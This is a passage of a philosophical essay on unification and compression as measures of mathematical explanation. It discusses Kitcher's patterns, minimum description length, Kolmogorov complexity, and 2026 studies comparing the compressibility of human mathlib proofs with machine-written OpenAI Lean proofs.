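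The single step is not a clear counterexample, because Kitcher scores the whole set of derivations, and an argument about one step may use a pattern that occurs throughout algebra. The failed conjecture is more interesting, because knowing where a pattern stops holding seems to be part of understanding it, and learners in the experiment on exceptions missed this. D'Alessandro knows of no extended philosophical work on the search for such obstacles as a form of explanation.

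One paper in the collection shows that an account that explains more can be harder to read. Its author, Robert Bryant, avoided a general theory that his readers might not know, and this hardly lengthened the proofs. He warned that the results would then seem "somewhat miraculous", because readers would not see why anyone might have expected them. The general theory would have explained more, as a unificationist would predict, but readers would have had to learn it first.

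The reliability of the classification is uncertain. D'Alessandro found the model's references accurate in every spot check, which shows that the passages exist but not that they are about explanation. The 20-60-20 split is his own estimate, with no second judge's for comparison, and filtering the results again did not remove the remaining weak cases. Gemini's summaries can also mislead. It listed logic among the fields with fewer appeals to explanation, but when D'Alessandro adjusted for the number of papers in each field, logic and set theory had the highest rate, at 1.32 times its share of the original sample. That sample contained fewer than 100 such papers, however. The collection is a useful source of examples, but it can't be used to estimate what proportion of mathematical explanations unify.

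### What a score could predict

These results suggest that a structural score could predict some of what a reader gains, but only if the reader knows the terms and can follow the derivations, and the two accounts cover the same facts. The more unified account might then help the reader deal with new cases, as the foot pattern would help somebody sort a ninth robot. There is less reason to expect the score to predict how easily the reader follows the account or whether the reader notices exceptions. It could not predict which of two readers of the same account will understand more, because the score would be the same for both.

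None of the studies described here tested even the narrow prediction. The experiment with the robots comes closest, because it included patterns that covered six and eight cases, but the experimenters varied whether people explained, not which pattern they were given. In a direct test, experimenters would give readers with similar training one of two sets of proofs of the same theorems, matched for length but with different unification scores. They would then ask the readers to apply the ideas to a new problem, to say without calculating what would happen if an assumption changed, and to identify a case where the method fails.

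## From counting patterns to counting symbols

Such a test requires a way to calculate the scores, and Kitcher's conditions don't provide one. One way to settle the cases they leave unranked is to write everything out in a fixed language and count the symbols. The count includes the symbols that state each pattern, the symbols that fill its blanks each time we use it, and the symbols needed to write out in full any fact that no pattern yields. The total is a description length, and the best systematization is the one with the lowest total.

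Statisticians call this the minimum description length principle. If M is a model, such as a set of laws or patterns, and D is the data, the total is

L(M) + L(D | M)

L(M) is the length of the model, and L(D | M) is the number of symbols we need to recover the data from the model. Petersen's *Multiple Patterns, Multiple Explanations* uses these two lengths to make Kitcher's theory precise, and illustrates the approach with curve-fitting. A straight line through a series of temperatures is short to state, but recovering the readings from it takes a long list of corrections. A polynomial with as many terms as there are readings needs no corrections, but is itself very long. Since we measure both lengths in the same units, we can tell how much complexity in the curve is worth accepting for a better fit.

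The table applies this to the 50 crosses, 30 between plants and 20 between animals. The figures are invented. Suppose that a result takes 10 symbols to write out, Mendel's pattern takes 60 symbols to state, and each use of it takes 2, one for the pattern's name and one to identify the cross. (Every system also has to state the parents' alleles, so the table omits them.)

| System | Stating the patterns | Using them | Writing out other results | Total |
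|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Mendel's pattern | 60 | 100 | 0 | 160 |
| Mendel's pattern, plants only | 62 | 60 | 200 | 322 |
| Separate patterns for plants and animals | 124 | 100 | 0 | 224 |
| Each result derived from itself | 5 | 550 | 0 | 555 |

Kitcher's condition (C) could not rank Mendel's pattern against the plants-only version or the split version, but Mendel's pattern easily beats both when we count symbols. Self-derivation does worse than having no pattern, because filling the blank in "α, therefore α" means writing out the whole result. Listing the 50 results in the filling instructions doesn't help, since it only moves the 500 symbols into the definition. Schurz and Lambert also excluded self-derivation, but they first had to sort beliefs into data and hypotheses.

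The contrived pattern that covered both peas and water also fails, because its length includes the definitions of "makeup" and "profile", which contain both of the original patterns. Putting "God willed that" in front of every premise just makes every pattern longer.

### What happens to stringency

A pattern's schematic argument corresponds to the body of a definition, and its blanks correspond to what programmers call arguments, the values we supply each time we use the definition. A stricter pattern takes fewer bits to use, so stringency doesn't need a separate term. If a blank allows 64 fillings, specifying one takes 6 bits, since 2⁶ = 64. If it allows only 4, specifying one takes 2 bits. But stating the restriction also takes bits, so adding it saves bits overall only if we use the pattern often enough.

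This shows why splitting Mendel's pattern into one for plants and one for animals gains nothing. Suppose each use also has to name one of 64 kinds of organism, half of them plants and half animals. With a single pattern, the name takes 6 bits. With two patterns, the name takes only 5 bits, but we need 1 more to say which pattern we are using. Each use still takes 6 bits, and we have an extra pattern to define.

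The correspondence is imperfect, however. Kitcher counts a stricter pattern as better even when the restriction saves no symbols. His patterns can also come with comments about their limits and possible corrections. *Varying the explanatory span* (2019), which applies his account to computer simulations, uses these comments for explanatory information that does not fit into a schematic sentence. A code has to use extra symbols to include this information or leave it out.

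The most important difference is that Kitcher cares about the steps of a derivation, while a code only has to reproduce the facts. It can use any rule that does this, and the number of steps the rule takes does not affect the code's length.

### A fragment used five times

*Direct cognition problem* (Gromov and Evdokimov, 2026) gives an exact rule for how much we save by naming a repeated piece of a proof. The paper's program starts from three axioms of propositional logic, derives theorems without a given target, and looks for proof fragments worth reusing.

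Suppose a fragment of b symbols occurs r times. Written out in full, its occurrences take rb symbols. If we define it once and then refer to it by name, the r references take one symbol each, and the definition takes b symbols plus one for a header. The saving is therefore

rb − (r + b + 1) = (r − 1)(b − 1) − 2

If a 10-symbol fragment occurs 5 times, naming it replaces the original 50 symbols with 5 references and an 11-symbol definition, or 16 symbols in all. The saving is 4 × 9 − 2 = 34. Naming a fragment that occurs only once adds two symbols, however long the fragment is. Similarly, under Friedman's definition, a law with only one independently acceptable consequence doesn't explain that consequence.

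The result depends on several assumptions about the code:

- An axiom's name, an application of a rule and a reference to a fragment each count as one symbol. A reference therefore costs the same whether there are two named fragments or a thousand. In bits, choosing one of two takes 1 and choosing one of a thousand takes about 10.
- The original 50 symbols assume that we write the fragment out every time. Gromov and Evdokimov's archive already stores identical subproofs only once, so the 34 symbols are not a saving in storage.
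- The fragments have no open premises, and the count ignores the substitutions that adapt a general result to a particular case. So there are no blanks to pay for.

The last assumption matters most here, because Kitcher's patterns do have blanks. The rule extends easily to cover them. If k of the fragment's b symbols are separate blanks, and each takes one symbol to fill, then each use takes 1 + k symbols and the saving is r(b − 1 − k) − (b + 1). With 5 uses of a 10-symbol fragment, two blanks reduce the saving from 34 to 24, and six reduce it to 4. With seven blanks, naming the fragment takes one more symbol than it saves. Kitcher introduced stringency to exclude patterns that are nearly all blanks.

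Gromov and Evdokimov's program adds whichever fragment saves the most, recalculates, and stops when no candidate saves anything. They point out that this procedure may not find the shortest possible code. They also don't claim that the saving measures a lemma's value to human mathematicians.

### Changing the language

The number of symbols also depends on the language we use. Andrey Kolmogorov and others developed a theory in the 1960s that limits how much this matters. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K_U(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when written in U, a universal programming language, which is one in which we can write any program. A string of a million 1s has low complexity, because a short program can print it. Most strings of a million random digits have no description much shorter than themselves.

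According to the invariance theorem, for any two universal languages U and V there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

To see why, suppose we write a program in U that runs programs written in V. Putting this interpreter in front of any V program for x gives a U program for x. The same works in the other direction, so c is at most the length of the longer interpreter and does not depend on x. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* therefore calls the shortest description length "asymptotically unique and objective".

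"Asymptotically" is an important qualification. If c is 10,000 bits and the shortest description of our data is 10 million bits long, a change of language shifts the length by at most 0.1%. If the data are 50 crosses that we can describe in a few hundred bits, the theorem is of little use, because it allows a shift many times longer than the description. Even a large body of data may not be enough to compare two theories. If the length for each theory can shift by 10,000 bits, the gap between them can change by 20,000. If one theory saves one bit more per observation than its rival, we need over 20,000 observations to be sure that a change of language won't reverse their ranking.

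The constant also depends on which two languages we compare, and no single limit covers every pair. In a language with Scorzato's symbol Ξ built in, the fundamental equations of physics are trivially short. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because an interpreter for that language would have to contain the equations. But we still need a reason not to start with that language.

Scorzato's reason is that we cannot measure Ξ properly. Scientists report a measurement as a central value with a margin of error, which is a single interval. When we translate an ordinary measurement into a value of Ξ, that interval can break into separate pieces. He therefore requires a theory's basic properties to be ones that we can measure in the usual way, and argues that this gives each theory a minimum length that does not otherwise depend on the language. This is a good answer for physics and does not refer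 to readers, but it doesn't help with pure mathematics, where there is nothing to measure.

### Why nobody can calculate the minimum

No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, we could use it in a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose complexity is over a billion bits. The second program would be far shorter than a billion bits, so the string it printed would have a short description, which is a contradiction.

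We can show that a body of facts has a description of a certain length by finding one, but we usually can't show that there is no shorter one. Any score we calculate therefore depends partly on how we searched. One collection of proofs may seem less unified than another only because our compression program missed a pattern in it.

In mathematics, the shortest description would be the wrong thing to measure even if we could find it. We can list all possible proofs in order of length, and alphabetically within each length. Every provable statement T then has a proof that we can describe as "the first proof of T on the list". This description is barely longer than T itself, and a computer could eventually find the proof from it. But it doesn't show how the proof works or what it has in common with other proofs. A useful measure has to limit what the decoding program may do, and somebody has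 to choose that limit. Gromov and Evdokimov, for example, allow the program only to expand definitions.

### Understanding as compression

In *Understanding as Compression* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld applies description length to what people have in their heads. On his account, one person understands something better than another, in a given context, to the extent that the first can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate description. Someone who understands has a small "representational kernel" and can work out the rest from it.

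Wilkenfeld, who teaches logic, says that just before an exam his students might be able to recite more facts about it than he can. They may have memorized a derivation of 20 or 30 steps that he hasn't, but he can reconstruct it from a few rules and strategies. In graduate school, he knew a student who had memorized an entire proof that a certain logical system was sound. The student would have been lost if he had forgotten even one trivial step.

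This definition isn't audience-independent, because it compares what two people can do and because what counts as useful information depends on the context. For example, a logic teacher would not give a student credit for knowing which fonts the textbook uses. It could still be a matter of fact who understands more. Wilkenfeld suggests that in principle we could compare claims to understanding by their degree of compression. But we would need to know how a person's mind stores the information, and we cannot count the symbols in a mental representation as we can in a written proof.

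The result also depends on what we want to understand. In one of Wilkenfeld's examples, 22 data points lie near a simple quadratic curve. If we care only about those points, a tenth-degree polynomial may describe them more briefly than the quadratic together with a correction for every point. Wilkenfeld accepts that the tenth-degree polynomial then provides more understanding. The quadratic is better if we also want to understand future observations.

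### The zip file

A zip file of a textbook is shorter than the textbook, but nobody can read it. So a short description isn't enough for understanding. Wilkenfeld replies that understanding is something people have. A computer can store a proof by recording which strings of symbols repeat, but he thinks it would be extremely surprising if a person could.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) discuss the same objection in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which is about explaining how neural networks work. They regard good explanations as a kind of compression, and they answer that only compressions that facilitate understanding are explanations. That is surely right, but it makes the measure depend on the reader again, because we would have to know which compressions help people understand before we could use compression to measure understanding.

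Petersen restricts which compressions count as explanations without referring to a reader. If a long string contains more 1s than 0s, we can use that fact to compress it, but it doesn't explain why there are more 1s. He therefore defines a proper explanation of some data as the program part of their shortest possible description, or the shortest such part if several descriptions tie. Any other pattern that compresses the data partly explains them if it provides information about the proper explanation. For instance, the shortest description of a long temperature record would very likely include the daily cycle, so the cycle partly explains the record.

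This definition is audience-independent once we fix the data and the programming language. But Petersen admits that we will rarely know whether a pattern belongs to the shortest description, since we can't compute that description. The definition also doesn't guarantee that a person could read the proper explanation, so it doesn't fully answer the objection about the zip file.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, ask what a compression captures the structure of. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's records with shorthand. Kepler's laws let us predict where Venus will be, while the shorthand only helps shorten other texts in the same notation. A zip program likewise picks up repeated strings and common symbols, which are features of the text and not of its subject.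 So we can distinguish useful compressions by what they let us predict. Someone still has to say what we want to predict, but doesn't have to ask readers what they understand.

Symbol counts can also explain a case in which a smaller vocabulary makes things harder. All the connectives of propositional logic are definable from one, the Sheffer stroke, where A ↑ B means "not both A and B". Paul Humphreys argued in 1993 that a logic based on the stroke is more unified than the usual one but harder to understand. Wilkenfeld's answer is that most of us could only memorize it. Queloz and Beckmann answer that the stroke shortens the list of connectives but lengthens almost everything we write with them. Ignoring brackets, "A or B" takes 3 symbols in the usual notation and 7 with the stroke:

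(A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B)

"A if and only if B" goes from 3 symbols to 23. If we allow definitions, and each adds one extra symbol as before, defining "or" shortens the total from its third use, and defining "if and only if" does so from its second. The shortest code for ordinary reasoning would therefore include the familiar connectives again, without anyone having to judge which system is easier to understand.

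But Queloz and Beckmann also think people need models that are simple enough to remember, demonstrate to others and teach. They therefore weight the model's length by λ and minimize L(D | M) + λL(M). Suppose one model takes 100 bits and leaves 500 bits of corrections, while another takes 300 and leaves 250. With λ = 1, the second model has the lower total, 550 against 600. With λ = 2, the first does, 700 against 850. They say a theoretical physicist might reasonably choose a high λ and an ethnographer a low one. Description length was supposed to settle the trade-off between a short model and few corrections, but the result now depends on λ, and the choice of λ depends partly on what readers can manage.

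### Running the code backwards

Description length handles the irrelevant hexing of the salt well, because "salt dissolves in water" is shorter than "hexed salt dissolves in water" and covers more samples. It works less well for the town records in which every member of the Rotary club was bald. The shortest code for those records would probably include that generalization, because one sentence replaces separate entries for the baldness of 200 men.

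Asymmetry is harder to account for. *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (2022) repeats Kitcher's expectation that patterns with the causes reversed will generally yield fewer phenomena. If that were true, more facts would have to be written out in a backward code, so it would usually be longer.

To test this, suppose ten towers stand on level ground and we record their heights, the sun's angle at eight times of day, and the lengths of the 80 shadows. That makes 98 numbers. A forward code stores only the 10 heights and 8 angles, which is 18 numbers, and calculates each shadow length M from the height H and angle θ using M = H / tan θ. A backward code can store the 8 angles and the 10 shadow lengths from the first time of day, which is also 18 numbers. It calculates the heights from H = M × tan θ, and then the other 70 shadow lengths from the heights.

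The forward code is a few symbols shorter, because the backward code needs one more formula. But this difference stays the same however many towers we add, and it is so small that a change of language can easily reverse it. We could make the backward code much longer by banning any calculation of shadows from heights, but that would assume the direction of explanation we are trying to derive.

Neither direction has an advantage for the ball thrown into the air, since its initial and final states each take two numbers to write down. More generally, any program that prints a record forwards will print it backwards if we add an instruction to reverse the order. The shortest programs for the two versions therefore differ in length by at most about the length of that instruction.

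To record all three temperatures when hot and cold water mix, we need to state two numbers in either a forward or a backward code. In a forward code, we state the initial 20°C and 80°C and calculate the final 50°C. In a backward code, we can state the final 50°C and the initial 20°C and calculate the initial 80°C. Jones's argument from entropy seemed to give forward patterns an advantage here, because the final temperature doesn't determine the initial ones. But the backward code starts from one number instead of two, so adding an initial temperature only makes it as long as the forward code.

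This is an instance of a general result. Let K(y | x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs y when we give it x. Then

K(x) + K(y | x) ≈ K(y) + K(x | y)

and the difference between the two sides grows at most logarithmically with the complexity of x and y. So it makes almost no difference to the shortest total length whether we describe the cause first or the effect first.

Wilkenfeld does not try to derive a direction of explanation from compression. He thinks that in some contexts, understanding the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand mainly means grasping that it helped cause the First World War. He is willing to grant that explaining why an event occurred always requires citing its causes, but he thinks this is only because someone who asks "why" is asking for causes.

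## Compression measured in human and machine-written proofs, 2026

Calculating a description length requires derivations written out in full in a fixed language. This would be very hard for biology or physics, but mathematicians have already done it for a large part of mathematics so that computers can check their proofs. Two studies use these proofs to measure how much reusing definitions and lemmas shortens them. *Compression Is All You Need* (Aksenov, Bodnia et al., 2026) studies proofs written by people, and *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compares human-written with machine-written proofs.

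### Lean, mathlib and OpenAI's release

Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The user states a theorem and usually proves it with commands called tactics, which can do as little as apply a single lemma or as much as solve a whole problem in integer arithmetic. Lean turns the tactics into a proof term, which spells out every logical step, and a small program called the kernel checks the term. A proof term is a tree in which each step branches into the steps it depends on, so we can measure its size by counting the steps.

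Both studies use mathlib, Lean's main shared library, to represent human mathematics. Hundreds of people have written the library over several years, and other contributors review each proof before accepting it.

The machine-written proofs come mostly from OpenAI, which released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October 2026. The manuscripts are grouped into 372 families of results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt.

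Mathematicians have not yet checked most of this work. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of the release, and Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI revised another 14. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof at that point. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave the same figure at the end of November. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he worries about the proofs that Lean has not checked.

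Even when Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement may not match the manuscript. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Alexander Bastounis, Fabian Circelli and Anders Hansen found differences between the paper and its Lean version. In one estimate, for example, the paper requires four additional derivatives and the Lean proof uses five. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, though not in the way the paper describes. So a score calculated from a Lean proof may measure a different argument from the one people read.

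### Unwrapping mathlib

Aksenov and colleagues argue that the mathematics people value is a tiny part of everything that one could formally prove, and that compressibility is what sets it apart. (One of them is the mathematician Michael Freedman, not to be confused with the philosopher Michael Friedman.) They analysed about 460,000 definitions, lemmas and theorems in mathlib. Each of these elements refers to others, which refer to others in turn, until we reach the primitives, the basic notions built into Lean. They define three quantities for each element:

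- Its *depth* is the length of the longest chain of references from the element down to the primitives.
- Its *wrapped length* is the number of tokens, such as names and symbols, that it takes up in the Lean source.
- Its *unwrapped length* is the number of primitives we get if we keep replacing each reference with the contents of whatever it refers to.

One of their examples is the lemma that if A and B are both true, then B is true. It refers only to primitives, three times in its statement and four times in its proof, so it has a depth of 1 and an unwrapped length of 7. A theorem that referred to this lemma twice and to primitives three times would have a depth of 2 and an unwrapped length of 2 × 7 + 3 = 17.

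In mathlib, the median unwrapped length roughly doubles with each level of depth. The greatest depth is about 300, and the longest element, a theorem in algebraic geometry, unwraps to about 10¹⁰⁴ primitives. But wrapped length hardly changes with depth, and its median is mostly between 50 and 120 tokens. Unwrapped length also doubles with about every 2.5 extra tokens of wrapped length.

These figures show how much mathematicians save by building on earlier results. The measure also captures part of what Kitcher meant by a pattern, because a general lemma counts as the same element whichever case we apply it to. But it doesn't account for the order of the steps, so two proofs that use the same lemmas the same number of times count as identical even if they combine them differently.

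### Adding numbers and joining strings

Aksenov and colleagues explain the saving with a simple model. Suppose our only symbol is 1, and we write each number as a sum of 1s. Then 999 takes 999 symbols. If we add names, called macros, for 10 and 100, we can write it as nine 100s, nine 10s and nine 1s, which takes 27. Three more macros, for 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, let us write 999,999 with 54 symbols. The numbers we can write grow exponentially with the number of symbols we use, and we need very few macros.

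This works because the order of the symbols doesn't matter when we add. When we join letters into strings, the order does matter, so there are far more possibilities. There are over a million strings of 20 letters that use only *a* and *b*, but there would be only 21 if we ignored the order, one for each possible number of *a*s.

A few macros are therefore much less useful for strings. Suppose we define 30 macros, which gives us 32 symbols including the two letters. There are 32ˢ = 2⁵ˢ sequences of s symbols, too few to represent all the strings much longer than 5s letters, so on average the macros can't shorten long strings by more than a factor of about five. Aksenov and colleagues prove that the saving is still limited to a constant factor if the number of macros of each length grows only as a power of that length. To do better, we need exponentially many macros.

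They propose that human mathematics behaves like the numbers and formal mathematics as a whole behaves like the strings. How well a system compresses depends on how fast its number of possibilities grows, and they point out that some systems in which order matters grow slowly enough to compress as well as numbers do.

The model fits mathlib only loosely. Each power of ten consists of ten copies of the previous one, so its wrapped length is constant while its unwrapped length grows exponentially with depth, as in mathlib. But in mathlib unwrapped length also rises with wrapped length, which is impossible if wrapped length is constant. If we include all the other numbers, the two lengths do rise together, but wrapped length then also rises with depth, which it barely does in mathlib. Aksenov and colleagues suggest that mathlib contains both kinds of element.

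They also don't know which elements of mathlib correspond to the powers of ten. Counting every element as a macro would include trivial abbreviations, but counting only definitions gives little compression. They call this a deep open problem, and it resembles Friedman and Kitcher's problem of deciding what counts as one law or one pattern.

### Does compression pick out the mathematics we value?

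The measurements show that mathlib is highly compressible, but not that compressibility distinguishes valuable mathematics from the rest, because a worthless library could also be highly compressible. For example, let T₀ be any theorem, T₁ be "T₀ and T₀", T₂ be "T₁ and T₁", and so on. Each statement after T₀ refers twice to the previous one and once to "and", so the wrapped length stays the same while the unwrapped length slightly more than doubles at each level. After 300 levels, the statement alone unwraps to over 10⁹⁰ primitives, but we have learned nothing beyond T₀.

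In *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) use repeated conjunction as their "silliest example" of how quickly formal mathematics grows, and remark that it shows how little of formal mathematics we would want to hear about. But if we give each conjunction a name, the result looks highly compressible. This is a version of the problem of conjunctions that Friedman was trying to solve.

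Aksenov and colleagues also have no measurements of mathematics that people don't value. Their evidence that most formal mathematics resists compression is theoretical. One example is proving that a long formula is false however its variables are set to true or false. Complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that for typical formulas of this kind the shortest proof is exponentially long, so no set of definitions would shorten it much. This is a good reason to think vast regions of formal mathematics don't compress, but some worthless regions might still compress. Compressibility may therefore be necessary for mathematics to be useful to us without being sufficient.

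Some of the compressibility may also come from how people write and edit. Authors and reviewers are likely to split up a definition or proof that gets too long, and Aksenov and colleagues say it is unsurprising that defining expressions don't keep growing.

They nevertheless suggest that compression could help an AI system decide which theorems are worth pursuing, and they propose two ratios:

- *Reductive compression* is an element's unwrapped length divided by its wrapped length. It is high where definitions save a lot of writing.
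- *Deductive compression* is the wrapped length of the proof divided by that of the statement. A theorem stated in 20 tokens and proved in 400 scores 20.

Both ratios are easy to inflate. One abbreviation in mathlib has a wrapped length of 7 and an unwrapped length of about 10⁴⁸, giving it a reductive compression of about 10⁴⁷. Aksenov and colleagues themselves offer a counterexample for the second ratio, the theorem that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols. Its statement is short even when k is enormous, but any proof within the system must be at least about the square root of k long. The ratio is therefore huge, although few mathematicians would find the theorem interesting.

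Adding unnecessary steps to a proof also raises the second ratio. The model avoids this by using the shortest possible expressions, but the mathlib ratio is calculated from the number of tokens in the actual source. This makes the ratio a poor guide to understanding, since a clumsy proof makes its theorem look more interesting.

They therefore suggest a refinement based on PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages. A random walk through the library usually follows a reference from one element to another, but sometimes jumps to an element that does well on the two ratios. An element's score is the share of time the walk spends there. This credits results that other results use, which seems a better sign of value than compression alone. But the walk needs tuning, because otherwise it may spend all its time on the primitives or on a few elements with extreme ratios. Barkeshli and colleagues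 also suggest ranking discoveries by compression, but want independent checks on the ranking, including human evaluation.

### When an intermediate claim pays for itself

Aryal compares human and machine-written proofs directly. OpenAI's Lean library contains 524 projects, and Aryal compiled a random sample of 96, about as many as a laptop could handle, with about 36,000 theorems in total. The machine-written proofs also include three smaller collections by other AI systems: a formalization of sphere-packing results, solutions to problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, and solutions to problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The human proofs come from mathlib and from two research projects, which serve as a second comparison because mathlib is more polished than most work in Lean.

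The study is about *cuts*, the logician's name for claims that a proof establishes along the way and then uses. Suppose we know a ≤ b and b ≤ c, and want to prove a ≤ c + 1. We might first prove a ≤ c, then use it to get the result. The claim that a ≤ c is a cut. We can eliminate it by putting its proof where we used it.

In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved that we can eliminate every cut from a proof in standard systems of logic, leaving the proof's *cut-free form*. This form may be much longer, because it repeats the proof of a claim each time the claim is used. In 1984 the philosopher George Boolos gave a proof of a few pages whose cut-free form would not fit in the physical universe. Some proofs in mathlib also have cut-free forms too large to write out, so Aryal's program stores each distinct piece once and calculates the total size from the number of copies.

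If a claim's proof has p steps and we use the claim u times, stating it separately makes the whole proof shorter when

(u − 1) × p > u + 1

This is Gromov and Evdokimov's rule for naming a repeated fragment, with steps in place of symbols. A claim we use only once therefore always adds to the length.

Aryal finds that 40% of OpenAI's proofs are longer with their cuts (intermediate claims) than without them, compared with 13% of mathlib's. He describes the extra claims as serving no purpose. But most of the difference arises because OpenAI's proofs contain cuts more often: 47% do, compared with 17% of mathlib's. Among proofs that contain cuts, the cuts add length in about 85% of OpenAI's (40 out of 47) and 76% of mathlib's (13 out of 17).

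A claim used only once may also help a reader by showing what the next few lines will establish. In mathlib, 74% of cuts are used only once, and Aryal says that these organize a proof without shortening it. Stating intermediate claims may therefore make a proof easier to follow even when it makes the proof longer, so this result isn't good evidence that OpenAI's proofs are harder to understand.

### Realized compression

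Aryal's other main measure tests whether a proof misses opportunities to avoid repetition. His program eliminates all the cuts and looks for identical pieces in the cut-free form. It then compares two sizes: the proof's size if we keep only the author's claims that save space, and its size if we name every repeated piece worth naming, whether or not the author named it. The program finds the second size by a simple search that may miss some savings, so the result is an estimate of what was available.

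Suppose the cut-free form has 1,000 steps, the author's claims reduce it to 800, and naming every worthwhile repetition would reduce it to 500. The author saved log₂(1,000/800) ≈ 0.32 bits and could have saved log₂(1,000/500) = 1 bit, so the realized compression is 0.32/1, or 32%. For a collection, Aryal adds up the bits saved in all the proofs and divides by the total that could have been saved.

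The table gives the results for proofs of at least ten steps. Its last column includes only proofs that do not call automated tactics.

| Collection | Proofs measured | Proofs with cuts | Longer with their cuts | Realized compression | Without automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mathlib | 143,448 | 17% | 13% | 73% | 86% |
| Human research projects | 3,195 | 33% | 26% | 61% | 82% |
| OpenAI | 25,928 | 47% | 40% | 31% | 55% |
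| Sphere packing (AI) | 3,553 | 54% | 50% | 14% | 33% |
| Putnam (AI) | 353 | 73% | 67% | 30% | Not given |
| IMO (AI) | 29 | 69% | 55% | 33% | Not given |

Machine-written proofs clearly do worse on this measure, but the amounts are small. The average mathlib proof saves 0.029 bits out of an available 0.039. The average OpenAI proof saves slightly more, 0.035 bits, but out of an available 0.115. Converted to length, the missing bits mean that OpenAI's proofs could be about 5% shorter on average and mathlib's a little under 1%, a difference nobody would notice while reading. A few proofs, including some in mathlib, miss much larger savings. One of these computes the determinant of the E₈ matrix. Its cut-free form has 561,653 steps, and the author's claims save nothing, but naming the repeated pieces would reduce it to 21,052 steps.

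### What survived the controls

Automated tactics are an obvious alternative explanation for the gap. When a proof calls one, the tactic writes a certificate into the proof term to show that its answer is correct. Certificates are very repetitive, and the author can't name anything inside them. Automation is called in 21% of OpenAI's proofs and 4% of mathlib's, so repetition that no author could have removed worsens OpenAI's score more than mathlib's. Leaving out all proofs that call automation narrows the gap from 42 percentage points to 31. OpenAI's projects still score worse than mathlib and the human research projects, which no longer differ from each other.

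Another possibility is that longer proofs are harder to organize. To test this, Aryal compared proofs with cut-free forms of similar size, and mathlib's proofs realized more of the available compression in every group above 30 steps. He also checked the program against theorems about cuts. Its results initially contradicted one theorem in more than half of the mathlib proofs the theorem applied to, which meant the program had errors. He found and fixed them.

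Several of his first impressions turned out to be wrong or exaggerated:

- OpenAI's proofs are longer than mathlib's, but mostly because they call more automation. Some difference remains without it.
- With 67 OpenAI projects, the lemmas they share between proofs seemed to save more than mathlib's do. With 94, the difference was no longer statistically significant.
- OpenAI's steps at first seemed as predictable as mathlib's to a simple statistical model. They were less predictable when Aryal looked only at proofs without wasteful cuts.

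He also concludes that once automation is set aside, OpenAI's proofs are "no more compressible than mathlib's". Here "compressible" refers only to what an author could save by making the best use of the claims already in the proof, so this does not contradict the 55% and 86% in the table. By that measure, the two collections show no clear difference. If we count every repeated piece, including those that nobody named, OpenAI's proofs still have 1.5 times as much compression available as mathlib's.

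If the authors' own claims save about the same amount in both collections, but this is 86% of the possible saving in one and 55% in the other, the second has about 86/55 ≈ 1.6 times as much to save. OpenAI's proofs contain more repetition that their stated claims don't remove.

### Mathlib as a yardstick

Aryal also compares the mix of steps in the proofs. He removes the names and most of the content from each step, leaving only its general form, such as combining two equations to get a third. OpenAI's mix differs from mathlib's 5.8 times as much as a random sample of mathlib's own projects differs from the rest. The ratio falls to between 3.4 and 3.9 when he treats each certificate as a single step, and in two stricter versions of the same check.

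This comparison doesn't control for subject matter, so part of the distance may be due to the two libraries covering different mathematics. For instance, the most distinctive pattern among the steps OpenAI's model wrote itself is a chain of inequalities, which is more common in some fields than in others.

Distance from mathlib also partly measures whether a proof follows mathlib's current conventions. Mathlib's contributors recently replaced one arithmetic tactic with an equivalent one, while OpenAI's library still uses the old one. If Aryal had counted the two as different steps, the distance would have risen from 280 bits to 316 with no change in the mathematics. The sphere-packing proofs are another reason not to treat resemblance to human work as a sign of quality. Of the AI collections, they have the most human-like mix of steps but the lowest realized compression.

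We calculate realized compression by comparing a proof with its own cut-free form, without reference to any reader, so it is audience-independent. People still choose the formal language, what counts as a step and how much naming a claim adds to a proof's length. We also need to compare with human proofs to judge whether 31% is low.

The selection of proofs matters too. Aryal had to compile every collection with the same version of Lean, and longer proofs were more likely to fail. The IMO collection lost 67% of its theorems this way.

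### Repetition and patterns

The program counts two pieces of a proof as the same only if they are identical, which is the most serious limit for a unificationist. A typical lemma is a general statement that mathematicians apply to different cases, so the program can't measure how much the lemma shortens a proof. Kitcher's derivations about peas and mice follow the same pattern but contain different alleles and traits, so this measure would not count most of what they share.

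Some cuts have the form "if A, then B", and a proof can apply them in several places. These conditional cuts are closer to Kitcher's patterns than fixed claims are. In Aryal's mathlib data, proofs that reuse them contain less repetition than proofs that reuse only simpler cuts. Aryal takes this as a sign that conditional cuts are used for abstraction rather than compression.

Realized compression is also measured one proof at a time, whereas Friedman thought that understanding depends on our whole body of knowledge. A lemma that shortens a hundred different proofs adds nothing to the score of any of them. Aryal came closest to testing this kind of unification in the comparison of shared lemmas, which showed no clear difference between OpenAI and mathlib. Aksenov and colleagues measured depth and unwrapped length across the whole library, including general lemmas, but only for mathlib.

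### Did anybody understand the proofs?

Neither study tested whether anyone understood a proof. Aksenov and colleagues say that nobody has yet systematically compared their measures with human judgements of interest. Such a comparison would still not test understanding, since a mathematician can find a theorem interesting without being able to follow its proof. Aryal says that his figures describe the derivations, not the worth of their conclusions.

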